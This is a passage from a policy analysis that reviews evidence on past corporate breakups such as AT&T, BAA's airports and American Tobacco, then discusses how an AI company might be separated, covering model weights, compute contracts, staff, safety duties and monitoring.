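Many people had feared that the breakup would harm Bell Labs, which had invented the transistor. To estimate how many patents Bell would have filed if it had stayed whole, Watzinger and Schnitzer built an artificial Bell from the patent records of IBM, Kodak and General Electric, weighted to match Bell's record before 1982. The real Bell companies filed about 107 fewer patents a year than the artificial one, a fall of 24 per cent, but about 16 more of the kind that later inventors cited most. The first result depends heavily on IBM, which makes up 49 per cent of that artificial Bell. The government dropped its case against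 IBM on the day it announced the AT&T settlement. If this led IBM to patent more, the estimate exaggerates Bell's decline.

Several other changes came at about the same time, including a new patent appeals court and the arrival of software patents. Watzinger and Schnitzer found that the increase fell only to 16.1 per cent when they left out software and data patents. Research spending in telecommunications also rose, from about 4 to 6 per cent of sales, which suggests that companies were inventing more, not just patenting more.

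The harder question is whether the breakup itself was necessary. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from 90 per cent in 1984 to 45 per cent in 1997, but the settlement had imposed equal access as well as a split. Crandall compares the United States with two countries that left their main telephone company whole:

| Country | Breakup | Equal access | New carriers' share of long-distance calls |
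|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | 35% in 1990, six years after the split |
| Canada | No | Yes | 35% in 1999, less than seven years after the market opened |
| United Kingdom | No | No | 27% in 1998, fourteen years after the first rival entered |

Crandall concludes that the gains came from equal access, which regulators could have ordered without a breakup. His comparison with Canada is persuasive about long-distance calls, but Canada is not an independent test because its new carriers included AT&T Canada and Sprint Canada, which could draw on experience from a market that the American breakup had already opened. Watzinger and Schnitzer add that innovation rose when Bell was broken up, even though American regulators had already tried conduct rules on the company for more than 60 years.

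Patent counts also leave out some of the breakup's harms. Watzinger and Schnitzer note that the United States had a $1.1 billion trade surplus in telecommunications equipment in 1978 but a $2.6 billion deficit by 1988. *Rethinking Breakups* (Hafiz, 2022) reports that union membership in the industry fell from 56 per cent before the breakup to 24 per cent by 2001. Unions were shrinking across the American economy in those years, so the breakup explains only part of that fall.

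### The 1956 alternative: licensing without a breakup

An earlier case against Bell ended in 1956 without a breakup, but the government made the company license all its existing patents free of charge. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) counted how often later patents cited each Bell patent and compared this with similar patents from other companies. It found that inventions building on Bell's work rose by 17 per cent, mainly because of young and small companies.

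The 17 per cent figure covers inventions that built on Bell's patents, whereas the 19 per cent figure for the 1984 breakup covers all inventions in Bell's fields, so the two are not directly comparable.

After the 1956 decree required Bell to license its patents, the increase in inventions came from outside telecommunications, because a company with a licence to make better telephone equipment still had to sell it to Bell. After Bell was broken up in 1984, the increase came from within telecommunications. Licensing seems to work when rivals lack knowledge, while separation or equal access is needed when they cannot reach customers.

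### The sale of BAA's airports

In 2009 Britain's Competition Commission ordered the airport operator BAA to sell Gatwick, Stansted and Edinburgh. BAA had owned seven airports, including the three largest around London, and had aimed each at a different kind of passenger so that they hardly competed. New owners took over Gatwick in 2009, Edinburgh in 2012 and Stansted in 2013.

The CMA's *BAA airports* (2016) compares these three airports with others in Britain, allowing for long-term trends. The CMA's consultants estimated that the three airports had handled between 25 and 34 million extra passenger journeys by 2015, an increase of 9 to 12 per cent. The consultants valued the benefit to passengers at £295 million, or roughly £10 per extra journey. Ryanair, the largest airline at Stansted, said BAA would probably not have agreed to the ten-year deal on charges that Ryanair now has.

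The estimate could be too high, because some of those passengers would have flown from another airport. A family that switched to Gatwick from an airport in the comparison group would be counted twice, raising one figure and lowering the other. The estimate could also be too low if the sales made the remaining airports try harder. Heathrow ranked 97th out of 127 airports for service in 2008 and improved greatly after BAA lost its other London airports. But new regulation arrived in 2014, and the CMA admits that it cannot cleanly separate the effects of the sales and the regulation. The CMA was also judging a decision made by its own predecessor.

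Even so, the airport breakup is probably the best evidence that dividing one company into direct competitors can help customers. But the airports were unusually easy to divide, since each already had its own runways, staff and airlines.

### The cost of lost coordination in electricity and rail

Vertical separation can also make an industry less efficient. A company that owns both power stations and power lines can plan them together, whereas separate companies have to negotiate. In 2012 the economist Roland Meyer used data on American electricity companies to estimate that separating power generation from the rest of the business would raise an average company's costs by 19 to 26 per cent. Separating only the long-distance transmission lines would raise them by about 4 per cent, he estimated.

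Officials can use such figures to work out how much benefit competition must bring to justify a separation. For a company that spends $1 billion a year, that is at least $190 million for the first kind of separation, but only about $40 million for the second. The figures are uncertain mainly because integrated and specialised companies also differ in other ways, such as their size and the fuels they use.

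Separation can also improve how a business runs. When American states opened their electricity markets, utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent power companies. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that these changes raised the reactors' operating performance by about 10 per cent, mostly by reducing the time they spent shut down. Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety had not got worse at the reactors that were sold, despite the longer running times, and had improved by some measures.

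The breakup of Britain's railways illustrates the risk of dividing responsibility for safety. In the 1990s the government separated the tracks from the trains, and the track company, Railtrack, hired contractors to maintain the rails. In October 2000 a rail broke under a train at Hatfield, killing four people. Railtrack had known for months that the rail needed replacing. However, one crash is weak evidence against separation, and Andrew Evans found in 2007 that Britain had fewer fatal train accidents after privatisation than earlier trends predicted.

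### Whole businesses and selected assets

Courts seldom break up monopolists, but competition agencies often make merging companies sell assets. The FTC (2017) studied how well this had worked by examining 89 orders from 2006 to 2012, 50 of them as detailed case studies (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Arnold & Porter Kaye Scholer Discusses FTC Merger Remedy Study*).

Every sale of an ongoing business succeeded, meaning the buyer maintained or restored the competition that the merger would have removed. Most, but not all, sales of selected assets, such as a few products or factories, also succeeded. A buyer of selected assets has to obtain whatever is missing, which may include staff, suppliers or computer systems.

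The study has limits. Hughes Hubbard's *FTC Issues Report Confirming the Effectiveness of Its Own Merger Remedies* points out that about a fifth of the orders in the case studies failed. The study period also ended before two orders, involving the car rental company Hertz and the supermarket chain Albertsons, whose buyers went bankrupt within a year. The FTC was also evaluating its own remedies. Merging companies have usually been separate until recently, so the 100 per cent success rate is a poor guide to dividing a company that has always been one business.

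### The dispute over whether breakups work

Crandall found little evidence that structural remedies had lowered prices or increased output in the leading American cases, apart from AT&T. The tobacco case is the most relevant to a horizontal breakup. In 1911 a court divided American Tobacco's cigarette business among three companies, with 37, 28 and 15 per cent of national output. Crandall found no measurable fall in prices, perhaps because three large companies can keep prices high almost as easily as one can. Ticket prices rose after a 1948 ruling forced film studios to sell their cinemas, but television was transforming the business at the same time.

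Crandall discloses that he was a consultant to Microsoft while it was fighting a breakup order. He argues more convincingly that governments often act too late than that a lack of evidence shows a lack of effect. The second argument is weaker because, for many old cases, nobody collected the data needed to settle the question.

Van Loo (2020), in *In Defense of Breakups*, argues that judges and scholars rely on old anecdotes and exaggerate how hard breakups are to carry out. Large companies regularly split themselves by choice, and governments could draw on that experience. These voluntary splits are good evidence that the practical work is possible. But a company that splits by choice picks a business that is easy to separate, and its managers want the result to succeed. In a forced breakup, the people who know the company best may want to prove that it can't be split.

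The AT&T case offers evidence both for and against breakups. In *AT&T* (2026), John Kwoka and David Ndungu stress that the government divided a huge and complex company "in two short years with minimal adverse effects". But a judge then spent twelve years policing what the regional companies could do. Crandall reports that they filed 35 to 40 requests a year for exceptions, and that by 1993 the average pending request was about four years old. Structural remedies are easier to enforce than conduct rules only while everyone can tell where one business ends and the next begins, and the internet had blurred the difference between local and long-distance service.

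### Which findings carry over to AI

The AT&T result should apply where one company controls something its rivals need and uses it to shut them out, and where those rivals are ready to compete. AI easily meets the last condition, since dozens of developers already build language models. It is less clear that AI meets the other two. A telephone maker in 1975 could not avoid Bell's local lines, but a developer in a dispute with Google can rent computing power from Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle. Nvidia's chips are the closest thing to Bell's lines, though Nvidia has no leading model to favour. Before predicting a gain like the one after 1984, an official should find developers or application companies that lost business because a supplier excluded them.

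Crandall's point about timing applies even more to AI. The AT&T case took just over nine years from the lawsuit to the split, while AI models stay among the best for only a few months. A breakup designed around a particular model would be out of date before it happened, as a breakup of IBM's 1969 computer business would have been. One designed around data centres or chips has a better chance, because those change hands and wear out more slowly. The line between a model and an application may also blur faster than the line between local and long-distance calls did.

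The lessons of horizontal breakups change for AI because models can be copied. Gatwick could go to only one buyer in the BAA breakup, as could each of American Tobacco's brands to only one successor. If a court divided an AI developer, both new companies could start with the same model. They would be selling nearly identical products, so prices might fall sooner than they did in tobacco. But BAA's breakup is no guide to whether both could afford to train the next model, because airports don't have to replace their main assets every few months to stay in business.

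The 1956 decree made Bell license its patents, and small companies found uses for them that Bell had missed. Because AI models can be copied, a government could make a dominant developer license its models in the same way, and this might again lead to new uses. But Bell's patents were already public, and most of them described nothing very dangerous. Once a developer has handed over a model's weights, nobody can reliably get them back, so this remedy suits only models that would be safe in anyone's hands.

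The biggest gap in the evidence concerns catastrophic failure. Patent studies count every extra invention as a gain, and the airport study does the same with every extra journey. If breaking up an AI developer led to 19 per cent more inventions, some might be dangerous abilities that arrived before anyone had learned to control them. The nuclear sales are the nearest evidence, and they suggest that new owners under commercial pressure can run dangerous technology safely. But those sales mostly gathered reactors under fewer, more specialised operators, and federal inspectors worked at every plant before and after. They therefore support selling a risky business to a competent owner under a strong regulator, but are not evidence that two competing halves of a frontier developer would be as careful as the original.

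## Choosing and carrying out a separation of an AI company

An official dividing an AI company should separate the business that causes the harm from the business that gives it the incentive or the power to do so. There are five plausible places to make this split.

### Five possible cuts

| Cut | Harm it addresses | What it leaves | What it could damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud from models: Google gives up Google Cloud or Gemini | A cloud company favouring its own models | A few large cloud companies that can still overcharge | The model business's cheap computing power and steady funding |
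| Models from applications: OpenAI gives up ChatGPT or GPT | A developer favouring its own applications | High model prices, and cut-offs that have other causes | Income that pays for training, and safeguards that depend on both layers |
| Chip makers from developers: Nvidia sells its stakes | Scarce chips going first to developers that the chip maker partly owns | Nvidia's market share, margin and software | A source of money for new developers |
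| Cross-shareholdings: Microsoft sells its stake in OpenAI | Weaker competition between a company and its part-owner | Supply contracts and technology licences | The value of the shares during the sale |
| Horizontal breakup of one developer | High prices, or too much power in one company | Ownership across layers | Research budgets, and control over dangerous models |

Narechania and Sitaraman think a separation could be most useful between cloud computing and the layers above it. A cloud company would then sell computing power much as a utility sells electricity, and would have more reason to improve that service because it could no longer profit from its own models. Bologa quotes Gail Slater, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who worries that a dominant cloud company could favour its own AI through lower prices, better access to computing power, bundling or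 technical integration. A separated cloud company would have no AI products to favour, but it could still turn customers away or overcharge them, so Narechania and Sitaraman would add an equal-access rule.

The official also has to decide where the models go. One option the AI Now Institute lists is making the big technology companies give up their cloud businesses. Gemini would then stay with Gmail and Google's search engine, and Google would keep its advantage in distribution. Jayapal's framework would remove that advantage by also separating Gemini from search, but Gemini would lose the search profits that help pay for its research. Google's TPU chips could stay with the cloud business, since Narechania and Sitaraman accept that chips and cloud services may work better together.

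Separating models from applications would be the most disruptive of the vertical cuts, because ChatGPT's subscriptions help pay for training and some safeguards depend on both layers. A developer can train a model to refuse a request for help with a weapon, but needs the application's account records to notice that one person has asked in fifty different ways. After a separation, the two companies would have to agree on how to share those records.

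Requiring chip makers to sell their stakes in AI developers is much simpler because it doesn't involve separating any software. However, Nvidia could gain similar influence by lending a developer money or guaranteeing its data-centre rent, so a ban on stakes would have to cover those deals too.

Cross-shareholdings are also easier to separate in theory than in practice. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is so large that it would be hard to sell quickly at a good price. Microsoft could instead distribute the shares to its own shareholders without needing a buyer, but the two companies would then have many of the same owners at first, as Standard Oil's successors did. Either way, Microsoft would keep its right to use OpenAI's technology until 2032 unless the separation order changed the contract.

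Of these separations, only a horizontal breakup adds a competitor at the model layer. It is also expensive, because each half would have to pay for its own research and training if both tried to stay at the frontier. Adding developers may also raise the total risk of an accident. A horizontal breakup therefore makes sense mainly if one developer is far ahead of the others.

### When two companies hold the same model

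If an AI developer is split in two, both companies can start with a product because models can be copied. But copying could also immediately give a second company all of the original developer's dangerous models.

The new company may be worse at protecting its copy of the model's weights. For example, the original developer might have a 1 per cent chance each year of having its weights stolen, and the new company, which is still hiring its security team, a 3 per cent chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − (0.99 × 0.97), or about 4 per cent, four times what it was before the separation. Either company could also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, or release it after the other had decided not to.

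An official could treat models differently according to their danger:

- **Models below the risk plan's danger thresholds.** Both companies receive the weights.
- **Models above a threshold.** One company keeps the weights and gives the other access through an API. The second company can receive a copy only after an independent audit finds that its security and safeguards are good enough.
- **Models that neither company can protect adequately.** Neither may use them until an auditor approves the safeguards, and a secure outside host keeps the only copy.

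API access would make the new company depend on its closest rival, which could learn a lot from the requests. The order would need to set the price, keep the requests confidential and give the new company enough time, perhaps two years, to train its own model.

A company that sells its whole model business could secretly keep a copy. The Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), its plan for the sale of Google's advertising exchange AdX, would have made Google disable its own version once customers had moved. An advertising exchange is hard to run in secret because it needs websites and advertisers, but a company could run an old model on its own computers without anyone outside noticing. It could also distil the model before the sale by training a new one on its answers. An order should ban both keeping a copy and distilling the model, and an auditor should check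 the seller's storage systems and its records of large training runs.

### Alternatives that leave ownership alone

The equal-treatment rule that Ramzanali and Wheeler propose would ban discrimination and cut-offs, and would also stop a developer from using its customers' data to copy their products. The EU's Digital Markets Act already bans similar conduct by gatekeepers, but Ramzanali and Wheeler note that the European Commission decided not to extend it to generative AI services.

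Narechania and Sitaraman explain that equal access needs equal prices, because a company could otherwise keep a rival out by charging it too much. Regulators have traditionally made utilities publish their prices and charge everyone those prices. But equal prices may not be enough when a company is its own customer. If Google Cloud raised its prices by a quarter for everyone, a rival developer using it would have to pay more, while Google would only move money from Gemini's accounts to the cloud's. A regulator can look for this problem by checking whether Gemini could cover its costs if it paid the published price.

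Customers may also be afraid to report a supplier they depend on. A regulator could test the supplier directly by sending identical requests through the supplier's own application and through a competitor's account, then comparing the speed and the number of errors.

Conduct rules can start sooner than a breakup. Digiday's *Pragmatism, not idealism, will determine the fate of Google’s ad tech empire* reports Judge Brinkema's remark that conduct rules could take effect during an appeal, while a divestiture probably could not. The Department of Justice objected that such rules would force the court to oversee "competition-by-decree" and make Google act against its own incentives. Google noted in its brief that the government's lead economist had agreed a sale would be unnecessary if conduct rules were well designed and enforced. That condition is demanding because Google's engineers would know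 best how to get round the rules. The brief also cites testimony from the government's technical expert that these engineers understood the products better than he did.

**Internal separation** goes further. The company keeps both businesses but runs them with separate managers, staff and accounts, and its model unit buys computing power on the same terms as everyone else. In 2005 the British telephone company BT agreed to something similar, putting its local network into a division called Openreach that had to treat rivals equally. The regulator later decided that BT still had too much influence over Openreach, and in 2017 BT agreed to make it a legally separate company, which BT still owns. A parent company that profits from favouring its own business will keep looking for ways to do so. Internal separation is still useful as a trial run, because it shows which connections between the businesses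 matter before anyone orders a sale.

**Utility-style regulation** lets a regulator set prices. The usual method starts from the revenue a company may earn:

allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + (permitted return × capital)

Suppose a cloud company has $40 billion of AI chips, $6 billion of yearly operating costs and a permitted return of 10 per cent on the chips. If the chips last four years, the company may collect $20 billion a year in revenue, made up of $6 billion for operating costs, $10 billion for depreciation and $4 billion for the return. If they last five years, depreciation falls to $8 billion and the total to $18 billion. The regulator's guess about how quickly chips become obsolete therefore changes prices by a tenth. The method suits data centres better than models, because the cost of answering a query can change a great deal before a regulator finishes reviewing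 it.

**Publicly owned computing** would give customers another supplier. Sitaraman and Narechania argue that a public cloud would hold down private companies' prices and serve people who cannot afford those prices. A public cloud with 1 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 would have had about 160,000 H100-equivalents, less than a tenth of what OpenAI was using. A cloud of that size would help many researchers and start-ups but would be too small to compete with OpenAI at the frontier. The government would still have to buy the chips, probably from Nvidia.

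An equal-treatment rule is the natural first remedy when a company favours its own applications. Public computing is a better remedy when computing capacity is scarce, and price regulation is better when a company has lasting power over cloud services.

### How long a separation takes

Beijing ordered Meta to reverse its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up that makes an AI agent. The separation shows how quickly a company can undo a recent purchase. *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that, from the beginning of June, Meta barred Manus staff from its internal data systems. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) adds that Meta told its own staff to phase out Manus, and that Manus's founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back.

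In August, Manus announced that it would operate independently again. As a result, it would delete some data going back to late December, and it urged affected users to make backups, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Manus AI To Resume 'Independent' Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2B Deal* (2026). Customers faced losing data even though this was a fairly easy case, since Meta had owned Manus for less than a year.

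A business that has grown up inside its parent would take much longer. Although Judge Brinkema refused to order the sale of AdX, the Department of Justice's plan is a useful timetable for separating software:

| Stage | Latest day after the judgment |
|---|---|
| Google lists the code it will hand over and the other systems that code depends on | 180 |
| Google signs a contract with an approved buyer | 360 |
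| The sale closes | 450 |
| The exchange runs on the buyer's systems | 900 |
| Customers finish moving | 1,265 |
| Google disables its own version | 1,355 |

That is about three years and eight months, before any extensions. A developer that released a leading model every four months would release 11 in that time.

### Drawing the boundary

The order should describe the business by what it does, such as training general-purpose models and running them for customers, rather than by naming particular models. It should include unfinished models and their successors.

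The company's engineers then list every system the two businesses share, including logins, billing, data storage and training software, and propose a replacement for each. An independent trustee should settle disputes about what the new company needs. Under the AdX plan, the trustee's decisions would have needed the government's approval.

The parent company also has to keep the business healthy until the separation is complete. The AdX plan called for Google to preserve the assets and run them as usual. For a business that develops AI models, this should include providing enough computing power for the next training run, because the parent could ruin the business just by leaving it with an outdated model.

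The buyer must be independent of the seller and able to compete. If it is buying an AI developer, it should also have an adequate risk plan before it receives the model weights. The companies best able to afford a frontier developer may already dominate other layers of the industry, so distributing the shares to the parent's shareholders may be better than a sale.

### Staff, contracts and data

An AI model business is worth little without its researchers, and a court can't order them to move. The AdX plan would have made it easier for employees to leave Google. Google would have had to identify everyone who worked mainly on the exchange, release those who joined the buyer from their non-compete agreements, and pay the bonuses and shares they had partly earned. The plan would have barred Google from offering employees more money to stay for 180 days after the sale, except in a company-wide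 rise announced earlier or with the government's permission. It would also have barred Google from trying to hire back those who left for two years.

These rules would not stop a third company from recruiting the same people. The new company would need money for competitive pay from its first day, and the order could require the parent to provide it.

Customer contracts move with the business. Some require the customer's consent to the transfer, so the company should ask early and should not use the request to persuade the customer to stay. The AdX plan barred Google from interfering in the buyer's negotiations with customers. Both sides can keep copies of most training data if the licences and privacy law allow it. Customers' conversations need more care, and people should have time to download or delete their own before the company transfers the data.

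### Securing computing power

Computing power is likely to be the new company's largest cost. Suppose a model unit spends $20 billion a year on computing power, including $12 billion for capacity that its parent supplies at cost. If the former parent adds a 25 per cent markup after the separation, the new company pays an extra $3 billion a year, and its computing bill rises by 15 per cent.

If the company can't raise more money, it has to manage with about 13 per cent less computing power. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability keeps halving every eight months, the company would be less than two months behind where it would otherwise have been. That is a serious disadvantage in a close race, but it would not push a strong developer out of the market.

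Also, the former parent receives the $3 billion, so not all of it is a loss to the public. If the parent could have rented the same computers to outsiders at the higher price, it had been giving its model unit a subsidy that competitors did not get. The public loses if the model company does less useful research or charges its customers more, or if the separation ends real savings from planning chips, data centres and models together.

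The AdX plan would have eased the transition by letting the buyer rent Google's cloud at a reasonable, cost-based price for at least five years. The buyer could have left with 30 days' notice, while Google would have had to give two years' notice if it did not intend to continue after the five years. The plan would have barred Google employees who provided the service from sharing the buyer's secrets with colleagues.

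A model company could have a similar contract that shrinks each year. If the $12 billion of computing power it buys at cost fell by a fifth of the original amount each year, its extra bill would grow by $0.6 billion a year rather than rising all at once. The company would have time to find other suppliers, and its advantage over competitors from buying at cost would end after five years.

### Naming who holds each safety duty

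Britain's railways showed the danger of dividing a system without making responsibility for safety clear. In AI, a cloud company may control the machines while a model company understands what runs on them. An order separating the two could divide the duties like this:

| Duty | Who holds it | What the other company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Test models before release and internal use | Model company | Provide the agreed computing power |
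| Protect the weights | Model company controls who can use them; cloud company protects the machines | Report any break-in immediately |
| Watch for misuse | Model company | Keep the technical records it needs |
| Report incidents | Each company, for what it knows | Report separately, without waiting for the other |
| Shut down a model in an emergency | Model company decides; cloud company cuts the power if the model company can't or won't | Practise the procedure together |
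| Delete retired models | Model company | Delete its copies and prove it to the auditor |

Each duty needs a named person with a deputy, a budget and the authority to act. The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team showed how hard it is for outsiders to follow safety work inside one company, and following it across two would be harder.

Safety staff need particular attention in a horizontal breakup. If a developer has three people who can test a model for biological weapons risks and all three join the same half, the other half can't test its models properly. The breakup order should stop that company from releasing or training more dangerous models until it hires its own experts or arranges for an outside evaluator to do the testing.

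### Appointing a monitor

Under the AdX plan, a trustee would have handled the sale, and a monitor would have checked Google's conduct with help from a technical committee. Supervision would have lasted ten years, during which Google could not have re-entered the market for advertising exchanges. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) reports that Judge Brinkema rejected almost all of the government's proposed protections against retaliation. An AI order should include these protections, because a monitor may learn about favouritism only from customers who fear losing access to a model if they complain.

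The monitor should be able to read both companies' contracts, interview their staff and inspect technical records without warning. It needs specialists in safety as well as competition, since a cheap contract could also weaken security. The companies should pay the monitor through the court, so that neither can threaten to withhold payment.

Montoya also describes a fund, financed with half of Google's revenue from its exchange and ad server, that would have helped websites pay to switch. A similar fund could help small application companies pay to rewrite their software for another model.

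### Measuring success

The official should choose the measures before the company is divided and record at least a year of figures for comparison. Useful ones include:

- **Independence.** In the example above, the model unit buys 60 per cent of its computing power from its parent. A reasonable target might be 30 per cent within three years.
- **Equal treatment.** The monitor compares the prices and waiting times that the cloud company gives its former model unit with those for customers of similar size.
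- **Competition.** Prices, new entrants and customer switching should improve more than they do around a similar company that nobody divided.
- **Investment.** Both companies' research spending and computing power should at least keep up with those of similar companies.
- **Safety.** Auditors record how quickly each company reports incidents and corrects weaknesses, and whether it has staff for every duty.

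The result of a separation should not be judged by a single measure. Prices might fall because a new company has stopped paying for safety tests, and incident reports might rise because its monitoring has improved.

### Signs that a separation is failing

An early sign that the separation is failing would be contracts that in effect reunite the companies. For example, the former parent might become the model company's only supplier of computing power, take a share of its revenue and get its new models before anyone else. The order should ban exclusive deals between the two companies for several years and require the monitor to approve any large contract.

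Another bad sign would be safety staff concentrating in one company while the other falls behind on tests. The monitor should count the safety staff at each company and check their skills, because a company could give safety titles to people who can't do the work.

The separated companies might also merge with other large firms. Wheeler warns that dominant firms could absorb their rivals in an AI bust, and a new company that has just lost its parent's funding would be especially vulnerable. The separation order should specify in advance who may buy the company if it fails and who protects its models in the meantime.

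A separation could also shift power from model companies to Nvidia if every newly independent model company came to rely on it for chips and credit. Bologa reports that ten civil society groups gave European authorities a similar warning about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, which they said could replace dependence on models with dependence on chips.

Finally, foreign rivals may gain on the divided company. The monitor should check whether they are also gaining on American developers that have not been split up. If they are, the separation is probably not the main cause. If only the divided company is losing ground, the monitor should find out whether it is short of money, staff or computing power. A longer supply contract might be enough to help it recover, and would be much easier to arrange than reuniting the company.
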